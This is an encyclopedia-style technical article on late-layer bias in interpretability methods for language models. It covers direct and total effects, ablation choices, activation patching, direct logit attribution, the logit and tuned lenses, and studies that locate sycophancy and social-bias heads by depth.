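# Late-layer bias in attribution and ablation methods for language models

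## How the effect of a component is measured

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. Much of it consists of localisation, in which a researcher picks something a language model does, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and looks for the parts of the network responsible. Researchers often identify parts near the output. Late-layer bias is the hypothesis that the methods themselves overstate the importance of parts near the output and understate that of parts near the input. Judging this hypothesis requires knowing what each method measures, which varies between methods.

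"Late" here means the last third of a model's layers, unless a cited study defines it differently. Relative depth, a layer's position as a fraction of the total, makes it easier to compare models of different sizes. It runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output.

### A stack of layers that add to a running total

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on one vector at a time). Each block computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result back to that vector. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage,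 Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers pass information through it.

Written out, as in the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the residual stream after the last of N layers is a plain sum:

r(N) = r(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + [a(2) + m(2)] + … + [a(N) + m(N)]

Here r(0) is the vector for the token itself, and a(k) and m(k) are what the attention and MLP blocks of layer k add. Only attention carries information between token positions. Each attention block has several heads that work in parallel and add their outputs separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that much of this research uses, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. A component is any part that a researcher can measure or alter alone, such as a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

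At the end, the model rescales the final vector to a standard size, and a matrix called the unembedding turns it into logits, one score for every possible next token. A further step converts the logits into probabilities. If one treats the scaling factor as fixed, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each component. Measuring how much a component contributed to a logit then seems as simple as looking up its term.

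Much of what components write has no effect on the logits when they write it. Elhage and colleagues found that the unembedding interacts mostly with a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to one another. What a layer writes there stays until a later layer deletes it. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) examined pairs of components in which one feeds the other partway up a model built like GPT-2 small. When what the first component wrote was scored through the unembedding, its correlation with what the second one read was −0.02. When both were scored in the terms of the reading layer, the correlation rose to 0.28, a modest link that the unembedding does not show.

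### The indirect object task

A task called indirect object identification recurs throughout this literature. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A model given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John". The task is appealing because a simple rule solves it (find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, output the other) and GPT-2 small is good at it.

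They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. Over more than 100,000 examples, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. The probability it gave that name averaged only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to most alternatives. A component that raises the logits of both names equally, for example by promoting names in general, leaves the difference unchanged. The logit difference is also a nearly linear function of the residual stream, whereas probability is not. They calculate that the same boost of 2 logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

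### Direct, indirect and total effect

The terms used to describe a component's effect come from the study of cause and effect in medicine and social science. Pearl (2013) retells a standard example in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. A birth-control pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself makes thrombosis more likely. So the pill has a direct effect that raises the risk, an indirect effect through pregnancy that lowers it, and a total effect that could raise or lower it.

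McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, applied the same definitions to language models. Let Y be the output score on some prompt, such as a logit difference. Let Z be the component under study, z its ordinary value on that prompt and z′ a replacement. Let M stand for all the other components between Z and the output, with ordinary values m. The expression do(Z = z′) means that the experimenter sets Z to z′ by force, whatever its inputs would have made it, and lets the rest of the network run. Y(do(Z = z′)) is the score that results. With each effect written as a drop in the score, the definitions are:

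Total effect = Y − Y(do(Z = z′))

Direct effect = Y − Y(do(Z = z′, M = m))

Indirect effect = Y − Y(do(Z = z, M = m′))

For the total effect the experimenter changes Z and lets everything after it respond. For the direct effect the experimenter changes Z but forces every other component to keep its ordinary value, so that the change can reach the output only through Z's own term in the final sum. The indirect effect reverses this. Z keeps its ordinary value, while the other components take the values m′ that they would have had if Z had changed. (McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which flips the signs and nothing else.)

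These quantities are hard to measure in medicine because they require comparing the same patient with and without the treatment. This problem doesn't arise with a network, because researchers can run it on the same prompt as many times as they like and read or overwrite any internal value.

The direct effect also takes very little compute. With the final scale held fixed, it is the difference between z and z′ passed through the unembedding. If z′ is zero, this is the component's own output passed through the unembedding, a calculation known as direct logit attribution, which requires no change to the network. The direct effect misses what the model computes at earlier token positions. The model predicts the next word from the residual stream at the last position, so only components that write there can have a direct effect. Anything the model computes at the second "John" in the example sentence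 can affect the answer only through at least one later attention head, so its direct effect is zero by construction.

The meaning of "direct" varies a little. Wang and colleagues' path patching alters a component only along chosen routes. They counted a head's influence on the logits as direct even when it passed through MLPs, as long as it did not pass through another attention head.

Direct and indirect effects do not generally add up to the total effect. Pearl proved a more complicated relation, which reduces to a simple sum when the system is linear. Logits come close to this case because the last step of a transformer is an addition, so the two effects sum to the total as long as the final scale stays fixed. This sum is not guaranteed when the effects are measured on probabilities.

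### An example with two components

In a hypothetical model, three components matter. An early component, E, writes a signal in dimensions that the unembedding does not use. A late component, L, reads the signal and adds 4 to the logit difference. A backup component, B, comes after L and adds 3 if the signal is present and L has written nothing. Otherwise, B adds nothing. In the intact model, L adds 4 and B adds 0, so the logit difference is 4.

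Removing E eliminates the signal, so neither L nor B has anything to convert. The score falls from 4 to 0, so the total effect of E is 4. Measuring its direct effect means removing E while holding L and B at their ordinary outputs of 4 and 0. The score then stays at 4, so the direct effect is 0, because E's own term in the final sum was already zero.

The results for L are the opposite. Removing L while holding B at 0 lowers the score to 0, so the direct effect of L is 4. If B can respond to the removal, it adds 3 logits, so the score falls only to 3 and the total effect is 1. The indirect effect of L is −3 because B's response offsets 3 logits of the loss.

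| Component | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (early) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| L (late) | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| B (backup) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who ranks components by direct effect reports L and misses E. One who ranks them by total effect puts E first, with L a distant second. Both have done their sums correctly, on the same model and the same prompt. (B scores zero on every measure, although it can do three quarters of L's job.)

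The backup in this example stands for self-repair, the tendency of later components to compensate for part of the damage when an earlier one fails. Even without the backup, the two measures would disagree about E. McGrath and colleagues found a similar contrast in a language model with 7 billion parameters. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, while the effect of the very last layers was almost entirely direct.

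*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), a study that breaks a model's weights into small parts and traces the influence of each on the others, argues that direct effects give the clearest picture of a part's role. This has some merit, because a total effect mixes what a component does with how everything downstream reacts. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead ask how well the model could have done without the component, which leads to the total effect. Pearl's view of the general case was that the choice depends on the purpose. The direct effect of the pill interests a biologist because it stays the same whether or not a woman is likely to become pregnant, but someone deciding on a treatment for a whole population needs the total effect. Similarly, in interpretability, direct effects suit someone who wants to know which component finally wrote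 "Mary" into the output, but they are not enough for someone who wants to know what the answer depended on.

### What to put in the place of a removed component

"Removing" a component is a figure of speech. The layers after it expect a vector, so the experimenter has to supply one, and the choice of z′ matters a good deal. The general name for this is ablation, and three kinds are common:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero.
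- Mean ablation sets it to the component's average over a reference set of prompts.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value the component had on another prompt, drawn at random.

Suppose a head writes 11 units in some direction on the prompt about Mary and John, and 10 units on average across prompts. Zero ablation changes the residual stream by 11 units and mean ablation by 1. If the head writes 8 units on another randomly chosen prompt, resample ablation with that prompt changes the stream by 3. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains that zero ablation removes both the head's average output and the variation around it, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

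Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation to zero ablation. They argued that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the average as a constant background. They also found zero ablation noisy in practice. They took the mean over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar of the task sentences but have no right answer. Every ordinary task sentence repeats one name, so a mean over those sentences would still have carried the information that a name occurs twice. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation as a deliberately harsh test, in part because mean ablation often failed to separate one group of heads from another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also used zero ablation for its main experiments, then repeated them with mean ablation to see whether the findings held.

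The measured effect of a component can depend heavily on what replaces its output. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of harm from ablation. It deletes information that the model needed, which is the harm the experimenter wants to measure. It may also insert false information, which they call spoofing, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or enters a state that never arose in training. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage, and compared it with other methods on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the damage under this constant was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. All four replacements carry equally little information about the prompt, so the excess damage must come from spoofing. It made up most of the damage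 that the standard methods measured for a typical component on this task.

Those figures do not separate early components from late ones. The two may plausibly differ, though, because a false value inserted early can disrupt computation in more layers. If so, ablation could make early components look more important than they are, which is the opposite of a late-layer bias.

### Activation patching

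A more controlled method takes the replacement from a prompt chosen for the purpose. Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect. The clean prompt produces the behaviour. The corrupted prompt is a close relative that does not. In the version that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out, the experimenter runs the model three times:

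1. on the clean prompt, saving the internal values;
2. on the corrupted prompt, recording the output;
3. on the corrupted prompt again, with one component overwritten by its saved clean value.

If the third run brings back the clean answer, the component carried something that the answer needs. The usual score compares logit differences:

patching effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

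A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Suppose the clean prompt about Mary and John gives a logit difference of 3.5. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the difference becomes −3.5. A patch that raises the difference to 0 scores 0.5.

The method's strength is that it finds only what differs between the two prompts. A component that recognises English, or the need for a name, has the same value in both runs and is therefore excluded. How the prompt is corrupted also affects which layers seem important. Zhang and Nanda tested how GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, recalls facts. When they corrupted the subject of the sentence with random noise, a clear peak appeared around layer 16. When they swapped in another real subject, that peak was hardly visible. Across their settings for this model, the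 noise method gave peaks two to five times as high. They suspect that noise puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, but they don't call the peak an illusion.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction. Restoring clean values in a corrupted run is called denoising, and it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Putting corrupted values into a clean run is called noising, and it tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use AND and OR gates to show that the two tests can give different results. If an output needs both A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one does not restore it. If either A or B is enough, denoising either one restores the output, but noising only one does not break it.

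In another of their examples, an invented model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to produce the answer. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words, while denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the neuron's clean value is enough to recover the answer, because that value already reflects everything computed before it. Restoring the head alone is not enough, because the corrupted prompt still lacks "Peace". When a late component combines several earlier signals, denoising tends to credit that component and miss its sources.

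The model with E, L and B shows a milder version of this. Suppose E writes nothing on the corrupted prompt, so the score is 0. Denoising E restores the signal and returns the score to 4. Denoising L also returns it to 4. Noising E lowers the score by 4 and noising L lowers it by 1, which match the total effects in the table. Activation patching can therefore give L an effect of 1 or 4, depending only on the direction of the patch.

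Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), reviewing earlier work in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, note that the kind of replacement can even change which set of components a study reports as its explanation. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) adds that patching needs a separate run of the model for every component, which becomes prohibitive in large models. This is why researchers find direct logit attribution appealing, along with attribution patching, which estimates the results of patching from gradients.

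### Three questions in one claim

The claim that interpretability findings lean late runs together three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

To check whether findings cluster in late layers, one would collect the components identified in published studies, convert their layers to relative depth, and count how many fall at each depth. A cluster near the output would describe only the published studies, which concentrate on certain models and tasks, and would not establish the cause.

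Testing whether the tools cause the late-layer pattern requires applying different tools to the same model and the same behaviour. The definitions of direct and indirect effects already give some reason to suspect that they do. McGrath and colleagues observe that units at the end of a chain of components will have high direct effects and units inside it high indirect ones, so a method that counts only direct effects will favour the end of the chain, wherever that lies. Other methods can favour early layers. Zhang and Nanda set aside the first few layers in their study of facts because the first MLP layer of GPT-2 has a large influence on the output whatever the task, and a method that ranks by total effect will tend to put that layer near the top. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) treats gradient scores, ablation scores and the size of each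 layer's update as measures of different quantities, and derives the pattern of their disagreement in transformers from the way gradients flow through the residual stream.

Whether the computation itself sits in the late layers is the hardest of the three questions, partly because it is not always clear what would count as an answer. In the invented model, E produced the signal and L turned it into a preference for one name, so a good description would mention both. The question becomes manageable when it is about a particular step, such as where the model first determines which of two names occurs twice. It is also independent of the second question, because a tool that favours late layers will give the right answer, though for a poor reason, when the behaviour really does depend on them.

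## Where published findings fall in the network

Nobody seems to have counted interpretability findings by depth. The closest thing to a catalogue is a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, which covers more than 200 papers on finding and altering the parts of a language model responsible for a behaviour. They tag the papers by method, so the tags can be used to compare how popular the methods are, but not which layers the findings were in.

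The findings in the table below were chosen to show how widely they spread across the network, so the table can't be used to estimate what share of published findings are in late layers.

Several of the table's rows come from steering, in which the experimenter adds a vector to the residual stream to push the model toward or away from a behaviour and looks for the layer where this works best. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) did this for seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, looked for the layer where a model's internal state best reveals that a misleading cue has swayed it. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, switched off heads they linked to social prejudice.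 *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* scored every attention head and MLP block on six tasks.

| Behaviour | Model | Method | Relative depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads shared by six tasks | Llama-3.2-3B | Attribution patching | 0.15, 0.33 and 0.56 | *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* |
| Recalling facts | GPT-2 XL | Activation patching with noise | About 0.34 | Zhang and Nanda |
| Seven behaviours, including sycophancy | Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral | Steering | 0.35–0.52 | *How Far Can You Steer?* |
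| The same seven | Qwen2.5 | Steering | 0.63–0.70 | *How Far Can You Steer?* |
| Sycophancy and related cue biases | Five model families | Direction read at the last token | 0.55–0.74 | Gupta and colleagues |
| Addition | Gemma 2 2B | Attribution patching, top 1% of components | Last few layers | *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* |
| Socially biased answers | Qwen2.5-7B | Masking heads | 1 (no other layer tested) | Han and colleagues |

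The earliest entry, a head in layer 4 of Llama-3.2-3B, puts 76% of its attention on the beginning-of-text token. It probably plays a general role rather than solving any of the six tasks.

### Sycophancy and related biases

Gupta and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. In one version the user mentions believing that a wrong answer is right. Other versions add distracting facts, supply wrongly answered examples, or insert a fake earlier turn in which the assistant has already chosen badly. There were seven such cues and five instruction-tuned models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Among questions that a model answered correctly without the cue, they separated those where it then switched to the cued answer from those where it held firm. They averaged the internal states at the last token in each group, and the difference between the averages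 gave a direction:

d = (mean when switched − mean when held) / length of that difference

The researchers tested each direction on a dataset not used to compute it. The probability that a switched case scored higher along the direction than a held one averaged between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 by chance. When they repeated the test one layer at a time, the signal peaked at a relative depth between 0.55 and 0.74 in all five families.

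That range straddles the start of the last third, so it could reasonably be called either "middle" or "late". The evidence for the depth is also weaker than the evidence for the direction. In a causal test by Gupta and colleagues, subtracting the direction restored the right answer in 7–20% of switched cases, against under 5% for a random direction. But they subtracted it at every layer at once, so the test can't show which layers matter. Their estimate of the depth is based on where the signal is easiest to read, and they read it only at the last token, after the model has already processed the cue at earlier positions.

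Such a peak may be barely higher than the values at surrounding layers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted probes, simple classifiers that read a property from the internal state, at ten depths in each of three models. On 4,000 factual questions, probe accuracy in LLaMA and Qwen stayed within 0.01 of its maximum from three eighths of the way through the network onward. Naming a single best layer in such a case implies more precision than the data support.

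Reading a behaviour can also place it in later layers than steering it does. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) compared the two methods on the same behaviours. In Qwen, last-token readings best separated examples of corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), hallucination and sycophancy in layers 24–30, whereas steering worked best in layers 14–18. Much of this gap came from reading only the last token. When readings were averaged over the whole response, separation was best at or near the best steering layer for most combinations of model and behaviour.

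Where a finding falls also depends on the model. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), the best layer for steering refusal was 20 in Qwen, 10 in Llama and 8 in Mistral. For toxicity the order was reversed, with the best layer at 10 in Qwen, 20 in Llama and 21 in Mistral. It is therefore hard to assign refusal a single depth across these models.

### Counting components across tasks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* comes closest to a systematic count. It covers five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and tasks ranging from addition to science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, it ranked components with two fast attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching. EAP-IG averages gradients over several points between a corrupted and a clean input. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a signal designed to keep the same total as it passes back through the layers.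 The circuit for a task consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples.

These circuits lay mostly in the later layers, which partly supports the late-layer pattern, but the distribution changed with almost every choice in the analysis. Relevance patching gave later circuits than EAP-IG when the units were whole heads and MLP blocks. Under EAP-IG, circuits made of single neurons were earlier than circuits made of whole components in only three of 30 combinations of model and task. Restricting the circuit to the top 1% of components moved it toward the early and middle layers in every model, except on addition in the two Gemma 2 models, so the highest-scoring components were mostly not the late ones.

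The cut-off alone can determine where a circuit appears to fall in the network. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, one per layer. On addition, the top 10% of components under EAP-IG contained on average 23.7 MLP blocks and 0.3 heads. A circuit that includes nearly every MLP block will be spread evenly over the layers whatever the task.

The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. For the same task, the circuits from the two methods shared 23% of the components that appeared in either. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks shared 56%. This is good evidence that attribution methods shape what researchers find, although it doesn't show which method is more accurate.

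A task may not have a single correct distribution of circuit connections across layers. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) searched for pairs of circuits that perform the same task about equally well while overlapping as little as possible. Across common benchmark tasks, it found pairs with about as much overlap as chance would produce, and for the indirect object task, the two circuits' connections were distributed very differently across layers. Because the search favored dissimilar circuits, it does not show how much two ordinary analyses would differ. It does show that finding a valid circuit in late layers does not rule out an equally valid one in earlier layers.

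### The social-bias heads

Han and colleagues asked models questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. Models gave biased answers far more often when told to answer directly than when told to reason step by step. Han and colleagues proposed that certain heads in the last attention layer produce the bias and stay mostly inactive during step-by-step reasoning.

Their pilot test used Qwen2.5-7B and two sets of 100 examples, one with fair answers and one with unfair. They recorded the attention scores of every head in the final layer, picked the heads that ranked highly for one set but not the other, and masked them by setting their output to zero. When the model answered directly, masking the heads tied to unfair answers changed the unfairness score by up to 18 points, compared with at most 2 for the heads tied to fair answers. They took this as a sign that a small group of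 late-layer heads has outsized control over biased behaviour. But because they recorded only the final layer, they could not have found such heads in earlier layers.

Their full method, DiffHeads, does search all layers. It scores a head by how far its output points along a reference direction taken from the model's own answer:

score = average over answer tokens of [max(0, head output · reference)]²

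It computes this score separately for fair and unfair answers, then masks the heads that rank highly only for the unfair ones. On single direct questions, the share of unfair answers fell from 57.9% to 28.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 31.7% to 10.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. These large drops show the effect of masking the heads but not where the heads are in the network.

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, November 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the method on the same two models. Alam asked each model 60 questions in both styles, direct and step-by-step, with a persona that encouraged biased answers. A rule-based labeller marked an answer unfair if it picked one of the two groups and fair if it declined or hedged. The behavioural result replicated. In Qwen, 80% of the classifiable direct answers were unfair, against 22.5% with step-by-step reasoning, and the gap in Llama was similar.

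To compare heads at different depths, Alam standardized the scores within each layer, as DiffHeads also does, by subtracting the layer's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The residual stream's vectors grow with depth, so standardizing over all heads at once would rank layers instead of heads. Alam then subtracted each head's standardized score on fair answers from its score on unfair ones, kept the positive differences, and computed their centre of mass, which is the average layer number weighted by the size of the difference. To find the centre expected by chance, Alam shuffled the values among head positions 20,000 times.

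The original description does not specify which layer the reference direction should come from, so Alam tried two readings. The layer-matched reading compares each head with a reference from its own layer, and the other compares every head with a reference from the final layer. Alam treats the layer-matched reading as primary because it gave more reliable scores.

| Model | Reference | Centre of mass | Expected by chance | Share in last four layers | Expected by chance |
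|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Layer-matched | 11.72 | 13.5 | 6.7% | 14.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Final-layer | 13.63 | 13.5 | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layer-matched | 13.67 | 15.5 | 7.3% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Final-layer | 13.09 | 15.5 | 9.9% | 12.5% |

Under the layer-matched reading, both models' centres were significantly earlier than chance (p = 0.011 for Qwen and 0.021 for Llama). Under the final-layer reading, Llama's centre was still significantly earlier than chance, but Qwen's was indistinguishable from chance. Adding a second labelling rule gave eight combinations of model, reading and rule. Seven put the centre earlier than chance, and none showed the late concentration found with the original method.

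The centres of 11.72 and 13.67 are earlier than chance, but they correspond to relative depths of about 0.43 and 0.44, only slightly before the middle of the network. Standardization also limits what the test can detect. It removes the artificial advantage that late heads get from larger vectors, but it would also remove a real difference in how much each layer contributes. The test then measures only how much the ranking of heads within a layer shifts between fair and unfair answers.

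Masking did not support the original account either. After Alam masked the main selection of heads, the unfairness rate rose from 76.2% to 77.5% in Qwen and from 70.8% to 79.5% in Llama. Only one selection seemed to reduce the rate, by 12.7 points in Llama, but it left 31% of answers unclassifiable, so Alam excluded it as a broken model rather than a fairer one. To check whether the experiment was too small to find an effect, Alam masked the heads that ranked highly for fair answers but not for unfair ones. This turned 21 fair answers unfair across the two models and no unfair answers fair, so the procedure could detect an effect of that size.

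A further experiment casts doubt on what the score measures. When Alam varied the instructions, the choice of prompt alone explained 64% of the variation in the heads' scores. Among very short answers, being labelled unfair coincided with naming a social group in 59 of 60 cases, so the score could be tracking either one. This undermines the early result as much as the late one, because the score's centre of mass can't be taken as the location of bias unless the score is shown to measure bias.

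Alam's reproduction used 60 questions to identify heads, while the original study used 2,516 (though the pilot behind the late-layer claim used only 200 examples). Alam also ran the models with weights compressed to 4 bits and did not test how this affects the scores. The original study does not specify how many heads to select, and its equation for selecting them conflicts with its figure. Alam did not have confirmation of either reading from the original code, so a third reading might recover the late heads. Splitting the data in half gave nearly the same map of heads each time, with a reliability of at least 0.95, so noise is unlikely to explain the result. The late-layer claim for social bias currently seems to lack good support, and an early-layer claim would not be much better supported.

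### What a list of findings cannot show

Researchers' tools influence which behaviours they study. Gupta and colleagues needed questions with a one-letter answer, so they left out a test in which the user challenges the model over several turns. That test is arguably closer to everyday sycophancy than some of the tests they kept. Behaviours that unfold over many tokens are harder to score, so they are likely to be underrepresented in any list of findings, wherever in the network they are computed.

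Researchers also choose where to look, which token to read, how many components to keep and which result to put in the abstract. Each choice can move a finding by a third of the network or more, and the final-layer pilot is the most extreme example. Adding more papers to the table would average out some accidental differences, but it would not remove a bias that most of the papers share. If a popular tool were biased toward late layers, each new study that used it would make the cluster look more convincing.

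## What direct readouts count and leave out

Direct logit attribution may favour late layers because it counts only direct effects on the output. It uses the model's unembedding, as do lenses, a family of tools that translate a layer's internal state into a ranked list of words. All of these methods rely on an assumption about how a layer's contents relate to the output, and that assumption is least likely to hold in the earliest layers.

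### The logit as a sum

Before the unembedding, a transformer normalizes the final residual stream. In GPT-2 this step, called LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, σ. Let c(i) be what component i wrote at the last token position, with its average removed, and let u(y) be the part of the unembedding that belongs to token y. Leaving aside a constant that is the same for every prompt, the logit is:

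logit(y) = u(y) · c(1)/σ + u(y) · c(2)/σ + … + u(y) · c(n)/σ

Replacing u(y) with u(Mary) − u(John) gives each component's share of the logit difference in the indirect object task.

However, σ depends on all the components together. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the usual solution of treating σ as a constant, fixed at its value on that run. The terms then add up to exactly the logit the model produced, but they do not exactly predict the effect of removing a component, because removing it also changes σ.

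Suppose the components' unscaled contributions to the logit difference total 12, one head contributes 3 of that, and σ is 4. Dividing by σ gives a logit difference of 3, of which the head's share is 0.75. Without the head, the unscaled total is 9. If σ stayed at 4, the logit difference would fall by 0.75, as predicted. If σ shrinks to 3.6, the difference falls by only 0.5, to 2.5.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) subtracted each attention head's output from the final residual stream in a GPT-2 model and recomputed the normalization. Direct logit attribution's estimate of the resulting effect was off by 49% on average. In a version of the model fine-tuned to run without LayerNorm, the error was zero. The average covers all heads, so it does not show whether the error varies with depth.

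Even if σ never changed, the sum would still omit indirect effects. When an early component causes a late head to write "Mary", the sum counts that contribution only under the late head.

### Why early components score low

The sum covers only what components wrote at the last token position. In "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model can retrieve "basketball" as soon as it has processed the name, several tokens before it has to predict the answer. An attention head later copies the information to the last position, and direct logit attribution gives that head all the credit. A head can read only what earlier layers have written, so for facts retrieved this way, the method always credits a later layer than the one that retrieved them.

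*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits each head's term further, by the position from which the head took its information. In the example, this could show that "basketball" came from the position of "Jordan", but not which components put it there.

Direct readouts also give a score of zero to anything early layers write in directions that the unembedding does not read, such as the word-position information that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions. Content that an early layer stores in a different format from the final layer is more misleading, because it gets a nonzero score that means little.

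The third cause is that residual stream vectors tend to grow longer with depth, as each block adds to them. Growth of 5% a layer, for example, would make them about ten times as long after 48 layers. In GPT-2 the late vectors are so long that a check of the model's gradients needed 64-bit arithmetic, because 32-bit rounding errors obscured the small differences the check relied on.

Each block normalizes the stream before reading it, so the next block responds to the size of a contribution relative to the stream at that point. Suppose an early head writes 1 unit into a stream 10 units long, and a late head writes 10 units into a stream 100 units long. Each changes the stream by 10%, but if both point in the same direction, the late head scores ten times as high in direct logit attribution. The scores are correct for the heads' direct effects on the logits, but they are badly skewed toward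 late layers as a measure of how much each head altered the computation around it. Scores that multiply a head's raw output by a reference direction have the same problem, which is why Alam compared heads only within their own layer.

### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream partway through the network. If h is the residual stream after some layer and W is the unembedding matrix, then:

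logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm is the model's final normalization, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. Apart from the scale, the result is the sum of the direct terms of every component so far. It is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

The remaining layers add to the residual stream and also change how it stores information. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarizes Belrose and colleagues' 2023 case against the logit lens. The further a layer is from the final layer, the more the statistical structure of the residual stream differs between the two. The readouts favour some tokens over others and are unreliable in early layers. On some models, such as BLOOM and OPT, the method fails entirely.

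*Agentic Large Language Models* calls the logit lens highly informative in the final third of a network and says it often yields gibberish in early layers. "Late" usually refers to that same final third. A researcher who dates a concept by the first layer where the logit lens shows it will therefore tend to call it late, even if the model formed it earlier.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found a pattern in the gibberish in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. They sorted each model's vocabulary by how often the tokens occur in Wikipedia, and in early layers most of the logit lens's top tokens came from outside the 1,000 most frequent. This is probably because the lens always ranks some token first, even when its readout has little connection to the model's prediction, and that token will usually come from the less frequent group, which contains tens of thousands of tokens.

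### The tuned lens

To correct for the change of format, Belrose and colleagues trained a separate translation for each layer, consisting of a matrix A and a vector b:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A · h + b)

Training adjusts the tuned lens's A and b to bring its readout as close as possible to the model's final output. This reverses what the readout shows about the early layers. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues found that more than 75% of the tuned lens's top tokens were among the ten most frequent in the language, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of these early top tokens had changed by the last layer. They concluded that the model begins with statistical guesses and refines them using the context.

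Another possibility is that the guesses come from the lens. A lens trained to match the output should fall back on common words whenever it finds nothing useful in the layer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues ran two tests to rule this out:

- They compared the average probability that the lens gave each token with the average in the model's final output. The two matched, so the lens was not giving common words extra probability overall.
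- They retrained the lens with the word "the" counting for a thousandth as much in training. "The" remained the second most common top prediction in early layers.

They also pointed out that common words dominate only in early layers, although the same training procedure applies to every layer.

The comparison of probabilities is weak evidence, because a lens that ignored the prompt and always returned the model's average output would pass it. Some evidence suggests that the tuned lens comes close to doing this. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) examined the lens in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the network, the matrix A changed almost nothing, and removing b made the readouts nearly identical to those of the logit lens. Since b is the same for every prompt, the tuned lens's advantage in these layers did not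 depend on the prompt.

The retraining test is stronger evidence, because a lens that only copied average word frequencies should have learned to rank "the" much lower. But the test changed the weight of only one word. The argument from depth fits both accounts, because a lens would default to common words mainly in the layers with the least information it can use.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues found that in two models, words such as "the" first reached the top of the tuned lens's list at about layer 5 of 32, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so only near layer 20. If the lens ranks common words highly in early layers by default, it will be right early whenever the next word is "the". Some of the difference in depth may therefore come from the lens rather than from when the model forms its prediction.

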